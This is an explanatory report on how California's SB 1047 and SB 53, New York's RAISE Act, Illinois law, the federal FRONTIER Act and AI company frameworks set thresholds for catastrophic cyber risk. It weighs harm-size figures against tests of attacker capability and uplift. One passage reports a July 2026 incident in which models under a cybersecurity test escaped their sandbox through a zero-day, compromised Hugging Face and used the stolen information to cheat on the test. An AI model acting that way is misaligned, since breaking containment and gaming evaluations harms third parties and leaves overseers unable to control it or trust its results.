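# How AI laws and company frameworks define catastrophic cyber risk: by size of harm or by attacker capability

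## What are the two kinds of cyber threshold, and what are they for?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies and the legislators who regulate them both use thresholds to try to settle in advance when a model is dangerous enough to need special treatment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines thresholds as "predefined notions of risk that indicate when additional action is warranted". The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A safety framework is the document in which an AI company sets out how it will handle severe risks. Frontier models are usually the most capable models of their time, but SB 53, the law on such models that California enacted in 2025, defines them more narrowly as general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

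For cyberattacks, legislators have mostly set thresholds by the amount of harm, while companies have mostly set them by what a model can do. Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a new model. In its tests, people with no background in hacking use the model to break into a practice network, a job that normally takes a trained specialist a week. This suggests that the model lets a novice do an expert's work, at least on networks like that one. The results are only partial evidence about whether the model could contribute to a cyberattack that causes $1 billion of damage. Someone would also have to want such an attack, pick a target worth that much, get past defenders, which the practice network didn't have, and keep the disruption going until losses reached $1 billion.

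A model can meet either threshold without meeting the other. Novices might use it for thousands of small thefts, each far below $1 billion. Together the thefts might exceed that amount, but SB 53 counts the harm from a single incident. Or a model might be useless to novices but give a skilled state team the one step it lacked to attack a power grid.

A *harm-magnitude threshold* is set at an amount of harm, counted in deaths, injuries or money. A *capability threshold* is set at something a model can do, whoever uses it. An *actor-capability threshold* also specifies which class of attacker the model helps, and to do what, such as letting a novice do an expert's work.

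Actual laws and company frameworks mix the two kinds of threshold. One version of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the term "hazardous capability". According to a California State Senate committee analysis, this meant a model's ability to enable harms such as $500 million of damage from cyberattacks, where those harms would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. The definition thus combined a capability, a comparison with other tools and a sum of money. Company frameworks contain harm figures too. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared the published frameworks and found that xAI's framework defined catastrophic misuse as events with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages.

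Companies whose frameworks have no such figure still use the size of harm to choose which risks to cover. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists severity among the criteria for including a risk, and describes large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars, well above SB 53's figure. Most companies then use a capability as the threshold they apply in practice. The two framings therefore differ more in what someone has to establish before any consequence follows than in their vocabulary.

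### Attackers and uplift

An attacker tier is a class of attacker ranked by skill and resources, from novices to well-funded state teams. Uplift is what an attacker can do with a model beyond what the same attacker could do with other available tools. It therefore depends on both the attacker and the alternatives. For example, a model that saves a novice a month of study may save a state team no time.

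*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures uplift as a ladder. Each attacker starts with some rungs already in place, built from money, expertise, access and infrastructure, and the model adds some of the missing ones. At the top is a gate, the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for that attacker. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is to achieve, which is what an actor-capability threshold concerns. It does not represent how bad the harm would be, which is what a harm-magnitude threshold concerns.

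The alternatives are harder to hold fixed than the attacker, because new tools keep appearing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in mid-2025 Anthropic made its first assessment of a model's risk against a fixed 2023 baseline, whereas Microsoft compared its models with the tools and information available at the time, including models that anyone can download. A fixed baseline gives a clear benchmark, but a company may struggle to keep to it if its competitors do not. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". For example, if three successive models each cut the time an attack takes by a fifth compared with the previous one, and a company acts only on a cut of a third, it will not act on any of them, even though together they cut the time almost in half.

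Three more terms recur in both laws and frameworks. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists when an attacker first uses it. An end-to-end attack runs through every stage, from finding a way in to the final effect. Critical infrastructure means systems, such as power, water and hospitals, whose failure would seriously harm public safety or the economy.

An incident from July 2026 shows the first two together. OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment. According to the preliminary account that CSIS relates, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw (a zero-day), gained higher privileges, moved across systems and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. This is strong evidence for judging whether the models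 meet a capability threshold based on zero-days or end-to-end attacks. It is much weaker evidence for judging whether they meet a $1 billion harm threshold, because they were seeking test answers and a determined saboteur would have behaved differently. The incident is also hard to assess against an actor-capability threshold, because there was no human attacker to place in a tier.

### Four types of threshold

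The Frontier Model Forum sorts thresholds into four types by what they measure: compute, risk, capability or outcome. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a Forum paper, restates the four types for cyber risk and gives a trade-off for each.

A *compute threshold* is set at a certain amount of computation used to train a model. It is the easiest threshold to check, since developers can get the figure from their training records. It serves as a proxy for danger because models trained with more computation have so far tended to be more capable. The proxy is loose because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so the threshold can miss a small dangerous model and can also give evaluators too many large harmless ones to test. The Forum would use it only as a first filter, followed in the cyber case by a comparison with a reference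 model to see whether the new one is materially more capable. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* used it similarly, to decide which models the law covered, and paired its threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million.

A *risk threshold* is a limit on the combined likelihood and size of a harm. Older industries already use such limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation standard, under which a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers can apply these limits because they have data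 on past failures and understand how their machines break. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier AI, which may fail in new ways and whose effects depend on how people and institutions respond. The Forum therefore considers risk thresholds the most direct measure of what society cares about, but among the hardest to apply reliably.

A *capability threshold* is more directly related to the danger than a count of computing operations, and evaluators can measure a capability more easily than they can estimate the probability of a disaster. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum described this as the most common type of threshold for cyber risk in company frameworks. It also found that company thresholds were mostly variations on two questions: whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether an AI system can carry out an end-to-end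 attack without human intervention. The weakness of these thresholds, according to Ziosi and colleagues, is that they mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect factors outside the model, such as which attackers are active.

With an *outcome threshold*, a company starts from a result it will not accept, describes scenarios in which someone could use a model to cause it, and tests whether its own model would uniquely enable one of them. Meta's framework is the main example. The method ties the test to a real-world harm, but the scenarios have to be realistic and reasonably complete, which the Forum acknowledges is difficult.

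Most company cyber thresholds are capability thresholds, a type that includes the narrower group of actor-capability thresholds. The legal harm-magnitude threshold does not exactly match any of the four types. It is closest to the risk threshold, which needs one number for the size of the harm and another for its likelihood. SB 53 sets numbers only for size. As reproduced in a California State Assembly committee analysis, it defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition addresses likelihood only through the words "foreseeable" and "material", and does not specify whether a one-in-a-thousand or one-in-a-million chance of such an attack would be material.

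### What follows when a model crosses the line

Thresholds also differ in what they trigger. The lightest consequence is a duty to plan, which requires the developer to write down how it would handle the danger. A duty to test requires it to check a particular model for the danger. A duty to report requires it to tell a regulator or the public what it finds, or that an incident has occurred. A suspension stops the training or release of a model until something changes. Liability makes someone pay for damage, usually after it happens.

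SB 53's requirements are relatively light. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its main duties are to publish a framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office and report critical safety incidents. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have gone further by prohibiting the release of a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling what the bill called a "critical harm".

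Companies commonly use two thresholds in sequence. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first an enabling capability threshold. A model that reaches it could permit extreme harm if released without additional safeguards, so the company assesses it more closely and strengthens its protections. The second threshold concerns the risk that remains with those protections in place, and is used to decide whether release or further training may go ahead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework with such a rule, under which a model that meets a critical capability threshold "will not be publicly deployed without appropriate risk mitigation measures". Companies can set the first threshold fairly cautiously because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. An error at the second either keeps a safe product off the market or allows a dangerous one to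 be released.

### Two tests of a good threshold

The following sections cover two questions about each threshold. The first is whether it is *testable*, meaning that evaluators with the same access to the model would reach the same verdict before release. The definition specifies "before release" because almost any harm is easier to count once it has happened. Jackson and colleagues object that company thresholds rely on qualifiers such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant", which the companies do not clearly define. As a result, two competent teams could watch the same novices use the same model, agree on every measurement and still reach different verdicts on whether the help was significant. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgment here, and that this makes safety benchmarks hard to compare between companies.

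The second question is whether the threshold *tracks harm*, meaning that models above it do more damage than models below it. A threshold based on a precisely measurable capability fails this test if attackers have no use for that capability, or if defenders benefit from it just as much. Context can also weaken the link between capability and harm since, as Jackson and colleagues note, the same capability may be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another. The comparison is hard to run in practice, because companies add safeguards to models that cross their threshold, and a well-guarded model above it may do less damage than an unguarded one just below. A fair comparison needs models with similar safeguards, which real releases will seldom provide.

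A threshold can do well on one test and badly on the other. Evaluators agree almost perfectly on a model's compute, for example, but compute is only loosely connected to damage. A harm-magnitude threshold seems to do well on the second test almost by definition, since a model that contributes to a $1 billion attack has done more damage than one that does not. But evaluators have to apply the threshold before anyone knows which models will contribute to such an attack, and if they cannot agree on that, they cannot use it to sort models. With a capability threshold, evaluators can at least observe what they are assessing, but how often attackers turn that capability into damage is an open question.

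## What counts as a catastrophic cyberattack in California law?

California legislators have defined catastrophic harm from AI twice, both times in bills written by Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024, and the second, SB 53, became law a year later. The earlier drafts help in interpreting SB 53's provision on cyberattacks because they show several other approaches that legislators tried and abandoned. One draft depended on how much harder an attack would be without the model, and another covered any model that could assist in a cyberattack.

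### SB 1047: from "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

SB 1047 originally used the term "hazardous capability". According to a California Legislature analysis for an April 2024 Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, the $500 million of damage had to come from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. At that stage, covered models also included models likely to perform about as well as those above the 10^26 threshold.

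The words "significantly more difficult" made this a test of uplift. If a group could attack a water utility about as easily with published hacking tools as with the model, the model would not have had a hazardous capability for that attack, even if the damage came to $2 billion. The comparison was with a world that had no covered models, so a developer apparently could not have defended its model by pointing to a competitor's equally powerful one. That would have limited what the Frontier Model Forum calls risk creep, although the baseline would still have risen as weaker tools improved.

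Before training a model, a developer would have had to determine whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. If it couldn't, it could still have trained the model, but only with safeguards such as a means of shutting the model down. Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model before it exists. The committee answered that developers only had to decide whether they could rule out the danger, and that most of them probably could not.

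The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, objected instead to the $500 million figure, which it called "remarkably high" and "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing". It wanted to drop the figure for cyberattacks, so that developers would have to address the risk from any model that could facilitate attacks on critical infrastructure. That would have left a threshold based almost entirely on capability. Legislators kept the figure and removed the uplift test.

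In a June 2024 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that it removed the comparison because it thought the comparison exempted too much. Its example was a robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The robot's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife, so the harm would not have been significantly more difficult to cause without the robot, and the bill might not have applied. Wiener and the bill's sponsors said they had only wanted to exempt information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore replaced the comparison with an exclusion for harms that result from a model giving out publicly accessible information. It admitted that this was imperfect, partly because the information might be online only because another advanced AI had produced it.

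This was a large change for cyberattacks. The exclusion might apply if a model explains a well-known hacking technique, because the model is giving out information. But it does little to protect the developer when the model itself breaks into a network, even if the attackers could easily have done so without it.

The same amendments replaced the term "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" and added mass casualties to the provision on cyberattacks. Until then, the provision had measured harm only in dollars, so an attack on hospitals that killed many patients but caused less than $500 million in damage would have had to qualify under a catch-all for comparably severe threats.

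The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed in late August 2024, set the threshold at mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The model had to conduct "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" or provide "precise instructions" for one. Damage from several attacks could therefore count together. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties". Its definition of critical infrastructure covered systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect "in the state", so an attack on a distant state's power grid might not have counted.

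The phrase "precise instructions" covered attacks by people, whether novices or experts, since the bill did not specify who received the instructions. It is less clear whether the phrase covered partial help. For example, a model might find the one zero-day that a skilled team needed and leave the rest of the attack to them. That help could be decisive without amounting to precise instructions for the attack. The bill's catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity might have covered such a case, but a developer could not have been sure in advance.

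The bill defined an "advanced persistent threat" as "an adversary with sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources", roughly the top tier of attackers. The term appeared in the duty to protect models from theft and misuse, so developers would have had to consider skilled attackers when securing a model. But the definition of critical harm did not distinguish by skill between the attackers a model might help.

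Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model. But the bill did not specify what score would show that a model could cause $500 million of damage, so outsiders who repeated the tests and got the same scores might still have disagreed about whether it could.

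Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office, and convened a working group on frontier models the same month. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 2025 hearing, includes a long passage from his veto message. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He also wanted regulation to rest on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. In this passage, he did not object to the $500 million figure or to the treatment of cyberattacks.

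### How SB 53 changed before it passed

For a while, SB 53 again included capability in its definition of catastrophic risk. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (July 2025), describes the bill as it stood on 8 July. The bill then defined "catastrophic risk" as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The harm had to arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a "dangerous capability".

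The draft listed four dangerous capabilities, one of which was the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". This would have covered almost any capable language model, since even drafting a convincing email to trick an employee into revealing a password counts as assistance. In practice, therefore, the harm figures and the requirement of a material contribution would have separated catastrophic risks from ordinary ones.

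By 5 September, legislators had merged "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk", lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50, and dropped the words "scheme, or course of conduct". They had also moved cyberattacks into a provision on conduct without human oversight and removed the words "or assist". FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, lists amendments on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, so the change to cyberattacks came in one of those three rounds. In CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the bill had come back because the Assembly had substantially amended it since July.

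The committee's September analysis describes the changes since its previous vote as narrowing the bill to address opponents' concerns. It lists the incorporation of "dangerous capabilities" but does not separately mention the new limit on cyberattacks. It also omits the lower casualty figure, which is less surprising because that change widened the definition.

### SB 53's definition, element by element

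*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets every element of the law's definition.

SB 53's definition requires a *foreseeable and material risk*, so it can be met before anyone is hurt. SB 1047 instead defined a harm and prohibited releases that carried an unreasonable risk of it. Under SB 53, the risk can come from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it can exist before release, for instance if thieves could copy the model from the company's servers or if the company already uses it internally.

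The developer's activity must *materially contribute* to the harm. It need not be the only cause, and the law sets no minimum share. It is unclear whether the model must also have made the attackers more capable, which is often called uplift. For example, a model might do much of the work in an attack that the same criminals could have carried out without it. The text would support a developer's argument that the contribution was not material because the harm would have happened anyway, but also a regulator's argument that it was material because the model did the work.

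Under SB 53, the *harm* must be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. Deaths and injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in share value does not count. If a breach reduced a company's market value by $5 billion and did $200 million of other damage, at most $200 million would count. It is less clear how much of the cost of a typical cyberattack counts as property damage.

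The harm must arise from a *single incident*, a term SB 53 does not define. Suppose attackers use one model to disable 40 hospital networks over three months, causing $30 million in damage to each, or $1.2 billion in total. The July draft would probably have counted this as one course of conduct. Under the enacted wording, whether it qualifies depends on whether the 40 related break-ins count as one incident. If the attackers had instead reached all 40 hospitals on the same day through a single corrupted software update, the attack would be much easier to treat as one incident.

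The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of *conduct*:

- providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (the weapons clause);
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" (the cyber clause);
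- evading the control of its developer or user (the control clause).

One of SB 53's exclusions covers risks from information a model outputs, if people can find substantially similar information in a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model of any size. A developer can therefore cite a textbook or website, but not another company's chatbot, even a small free one. The exclusion is what remains of SB 1047's original uplift test. It matters mostly for the weapons clause, because the cyber clause covers a model's actions rather than the information it gives people.

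Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. If a US military unit lawfully used a model in an operation that damaged a foreign power grid, the resulting risk would not be catastrophic under the law. Foreign governments have no such exclusion. SB 53 also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The main definition already requires a material contribution, so this exclusion seems to do little more than reassure developers whose models play a minor part in someone else's product.

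SB 53's whistleblower protections use a second, slightly wider definition. It has the same harm thresholds and the same three kinds of conduct, but applies to any foundation model from a frontier developer, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. An employee could therefore be protected for raising a concern about a smaller model that the law's reporting duties do not cover.

### Which cyberattacks fall outside

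The successive cyber provisions differ in almost every respect:

| Version | What the model does | Target | Size of harm | Can several attacks count together? | Comparison with other sources of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, spring 2024 | Enables cyberattacks | Critical infrastructure | At least $500 million | Apparently, since the wording is plural | Yes, harm must be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model |
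| SB 1047, final text | Conducts an attack or gives precise instructions for one | Critical infrastructure | Mass casualties or at least $500 million | Yes | Only for publicly accessible information |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Conducts or assists in an attack | Any | More than 100 people or more than $1 billion | Yes, within one scheme or course of conduct | None |
| SB 53, enacted | Conducts an attack with no meaningful human oversight | Any | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | Only within a single incident | Only for publicly accessible information |

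SB 53's cyber clause does not mention critical infrastructure, so an attack on a carmaker or a retailer can qualify if it does enough damage. The target need not be in California. SB 1047's cyber provision was narrower, but the bill had a separate provision for models that committed serious crimes with limited human oversight, which might have covered an autonomous attack on an ordinary company. The main difference is that SB 1047 covered attacks directed by people when the target was critical infrastructure, while SB 53 appears not to cover human-directed attacks at all.

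A criminal group of five might use a frontier model to find flaws in a payment company's systems and write the malware, while its members choose the target, approve each step and negotiate the ransom. If the attack caused well over $1 billion of property damage, the harm would be large enough, and the model would have contributed materially to it. But the group would have supervised the model throughout, so the attack would not seem to involve conduct with "no meaningful human oversight".

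The wording supports this narrow reading. The phrase about oversight comes before "cyberattack" and the list of crimes, and grammatically applies to both. The drafting history also supports it, since the July text covered models that assist in a cyberattack and the enacted text does not. Courts often take such a deletion as a sign that legislators meant to drop what the words covered. Legislators also kept the word "assistance" in the weapons clause, which suggests that they knew how to include help for human attackers when they wanted to.

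Some evidence supports a wider reading. The law's opening findings express concern about catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", with AI-enabled hacking as an example, and malicious use normally involves a human user. Another provision requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The committee's September analysis describes state-sponsored groups using AI to attack power grids, and gives the ability to write malware as one reason for including cyberattacks. These passages suggest that legislators were worried about human attackers. They are weaker evidence about the cyber clause itself, because courts can use liberal construction to resolve an ambiguity but cannot easily use it to restore words that legislators removed.

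Published legal arguments for either reading are hard to find. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the definition repeats the clause almost word for word, which leaves the question open. The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organization had sponsored SB 1047, shortens the clause to "Autonomous cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion, or theft" in its AI Safety Newsletter piece *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. This paraphrase fits the narrow reading but doesn't argue for it.

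Even on the narrow reading, some attacks launched by a person would count, because the law requires an absence of *meaningful* oversight, not of all human involvement. If someone gives a model a target in the evening and finds the next morning that it has broken in and destroyed the data, there is a good case that no one meaningfully supervised it. There is probably no such case if the person approves every command. Intermediate cases, such as when a person checks progress every hour or approves only the final step, are harder to classify because SB 53 has no test for how much supervision is meaningful. A developer also can't know before release how closely future attackers will watch their tools.

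The control clause is unlikely to fill the gap. A group that steals a model or tricks it into ignoring its safeguards has evaded the developer's control, but the clause applies only if the model itself evades control. A model that follows the group's orders is also still under its users' control.

The gap matters most for attackers with little skill. A novice might ask a model how to attack a hospital, follow its instructions one at a time and report back after each. The model may have turned someone with no relevant training into a capable attacker, but because a human acts at every stage, the attack again seems to fall outside SB 53's cyber clause. Most company thresholds cover both help for novices and automated attacks, while the clause covers only the latter. Companies may still set thresholds for both, but the law requires them only for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

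The phrase "expert-level assistance", which would fit a novice attacker helped by a model, appears only in the weapons clause. It is close to a threshold based on attacker capability because it describes help good enough to replace an expert, which implies that the user is not one, although it does not name a class of attacker. If the cyber clause were worded the same way, a test of whether novices can do an expert's work with the model would bear directly on it. Under the current wording, such a test is relevant mainly as indirect evidence of what the model could do alone.

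The committee's explanation of the three clauses gives a coherent reason for including autonomous attacks, but it does not explain why legislators removed assisted ones. The governor's working group had recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The committee said that each clause represented something that would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. Its example was that a large-scale cyberattack once needed a skilled computer scientist. This argument about uplift applies as much to a novice with a chatbot as to a fully autonomous attack. The committee also stressed that models, unlike older tools, can act with little or no human prompting. On that view, autonomy is the extreme case of uplift, because the attacker's skill is irrelevant if a model can carry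 out the whole attack.

### Why 50 people and $1 billion?

The committees gave no reason for the amounts when they discussed the two definitions. In April 2024 the Senate Judiciary Committee called the harm that SB 1047 required "substantial" and reported the Future of Life Institute's objection to the $500 million figure, but did not explain where the figure came from. In September 2025 the Assembly committee justified SB 53's three kinds of conduct, but not its figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It also didn't explain in that discussion why the financial figure was twice SB 1047's, or why the casualty figure had halved since July. The July draft's figures closely match those in xAI's framework, but that doesn't show where either pair came from.

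Any exact figure will be somewhat arbitrary, but the missing rationale makes these figures harder to apply and revise. If legislators had chosen $1 billion because, say, private insurers struggle to absorb larger losses, that reason would help in deciding which losses should count and when the amount should change.

SB 53 also has no routine way of changing the amounts, whereas SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar figures for inflation every year from 2026. With inflation at 3% a year, $1 billion in 2035 would be worth about $740 million in 2025 dollars, so SB 53 would gradually come to cover smaller attacks. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions of frontier developers and frontier models each year, starting by January 2027, but its remit does not include the harm figures or the cyber clause.

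## What do New York, Illinois, Congress and the EU count?

New York and Illinois have adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including its figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The main federal bill keeps the figures but adds a clause on "cyber weapons", which seems to cover human attackers who get help from a model. The cyber clause in California's SB 53 appears to exclude them. The European Union (EU) sets no harm figure and asks companies to define their own risk tiers, mainly by capability.

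### New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December and signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its definition is very different from the one legislators first passed.

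The June 2025 version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) used SB 1047's term "critical harm" to mean the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm, through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon or the model's own conduct. That conduct had to involve "no meaningful human intervention" and be something that, if a human did it, would be a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

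This definition did not mention cyberattacks, so an attack would have counted only if it was such a crime under New York's penal law. Most serious break-ins probably would have qualified, because that law covers computer trespass and tampering.

The bill also counted "aiding and abetting" a crime, which might have covered some attacks by people. Suppose someone asks a model to find a way into a bank's network and leaves it to work overnight. The model finds one, and in the morning the person uses it to steal money. The model has aided a crime without human intervention. If the person had worked with the model throughout the break-in, the condition on human intervention would probably have excluded the attack.

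The bill had a separate test for harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor". Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. This test would have mattered most for CBRN weapons, where the bill had no condition on human intervention.

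An earlier version of the bill from the New York State Senate required only that the model act with "limited human intervention". That wording would have covered more of the intermediate cases that are hard to classify under SB 53.

The amendment replaced all of this. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) defines "catastrophic risk" as California's law does, including the limit to a single incident and the three clauses on the model's conduct. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that California's law has the same definition.

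The lower casualty figure widens the original definition, but several other amendments narrow it. For example, an unsupervised model might break into 10,000 small firms over a year and steal $150,000 from each, for a total of $1.5 billion. That total might have counted under the 2025 bill, which did not require the harm to come from one incident, but it counts under the amended law only if the thefts form a single incident. The amended law also excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere, and another provision in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* excludes lost equity value.

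The amended law also covers fewer models, only those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 2025 bill had included smaller models that a developer trained using a frontier model or its outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs to specialize in hacking could therefore fall outside the amended law. Newsom complained about a similar gap when he vetoed SB 1047.

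New York's drafting history also gives some support to reading the cyber clause narrowly, as covering only attacks that no person meaningfully supervises. New York's legislators removed the words on aiding and abetting, and California's removed "or assist". The New York deletion is weaker evidence, though, because legislators repealed the whole article and replaced it with California's wording, so they may never have considered those particular words.

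### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, adopts California's definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's alert, calls the definition "virtually identical" to those in California and New York. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same figures, clauses and exclusions.

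Developers can therefore use one assessment of catastrophic risk in all three states for now. But courts in each state will interpret the wording separately, and none of the three laws defines "single incident" or "meaningful" oversight, so a series of related attacks could count as one incident in New York and several in California.

New York and Illinois have a better way than California of revisiting the harm figures. California's annual recommendations for updates do not cover them. New York's new AI office must report every year from 2028 and can recommend updates to any part of the law. The Illinois emergency management agency has a similar duty from 2029. Either body could suggest a different dollar figure, although legislators would have to enact it.

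### The FRONTIER Act and "cyber weapons"

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft with the state laws and found that it largely followed their definitions of catastrophic risk.

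The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' figures, the requirements that the harm come from a single incident and that the developer's activity "materially contribute" to it, and the clause on unsupervised cyberattacks. It mainly differs in the first clause, which in the state laws covers "expert-level assistance" with CBRN weapons. The federal bill adds cyber weapons and replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available".

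The first clause has no condition on human oversight, so adding cyber weapons to it extends it to attacks that people direct. SB 53 seems not to cover the earlier example of five criminals who attack a payment company, because they supervise the model throughout. Under the FRONTIER Act, the risk of such an attack could count as catastrophic if their malware is a cyber weapon, the model's help was not publicly available and the expected harm is large enough.

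None of the bill's 22 definitions covers "cyber weapon" or "cyberattack". Malware built to destroy data or equipment probably fits the ordinary meaning of "cyber weapon", and a working zero-day exploit might. The term is harder to apply to intruders who log in with stolen passwords and use a company's own administrative software to delete its files and backups. They could do enormous damage without anyone developing or releasing a weapon.

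Courts often read a general term in light of the words around it. Because "cyber weapon" follows chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a developer could argue that it means only tools capable of mass destruction. A regulator could answer that the bill already limits the clause to serious cases by requiring more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so "cyber weapon" does not need such a narrow reading.

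The words "not publicly available" are also unclear. Taken literally, they might exclude help from any model the public can use, since that help is itself publicly available. The drafters can't have meant this, because the bill would then ignore most of the models that attackers are likely to use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office avoids the problem by referring to assistance "not otherwise publicly available". The bill uses "otherwise" in its exclusion for public information, but not in this clause.

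Even with that word added, the bill does not specify whether help from a competitor's model counts as publicly available. Its exclusion for public information covers only information from a source "other than a foundation model", but its first clause has no such limit. If a free, downloadable model can write the same malware, a developer could argue that its own model provides nothing new. That argument would get stronger as other companies release more models, a problem the Frontier Model Forum calls risk creep.

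The clause is close to a test of uplift, since it compares the model's help with what people could get elsewhere. It does not name an attacker tier, but it is probably easier to apply when a model helps skilled attackers than when it helps novices. If a model finds a zero-day for a state team, the team gains something that was not public. If a model guides a novice through published techniques and fixes the novice's mistakes, the information may all be public even though the tutoring is not. Whether the clause covers the novice depends on whether "assistance" means the information or the tutoring.

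The bill also covers likelihood in more detail than the state laws do. It defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given "the probability and magnitude" of both. This is closer to a risk threshold, but the bill sets no acceptable probability and no way to compare, say, faster medical research with a small chance of a blackout. The under secretary of commerce who would administer the law could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not change the harm figures.

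Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on 19 November 2026. A week later, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that no bill text had followed and described changes concerning state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add requirements on AI systems that help build their successors. Neither account mentions a change to the definition of catastrophic risk, so the July text is still the best guide to that definition.

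### Other federal proposals

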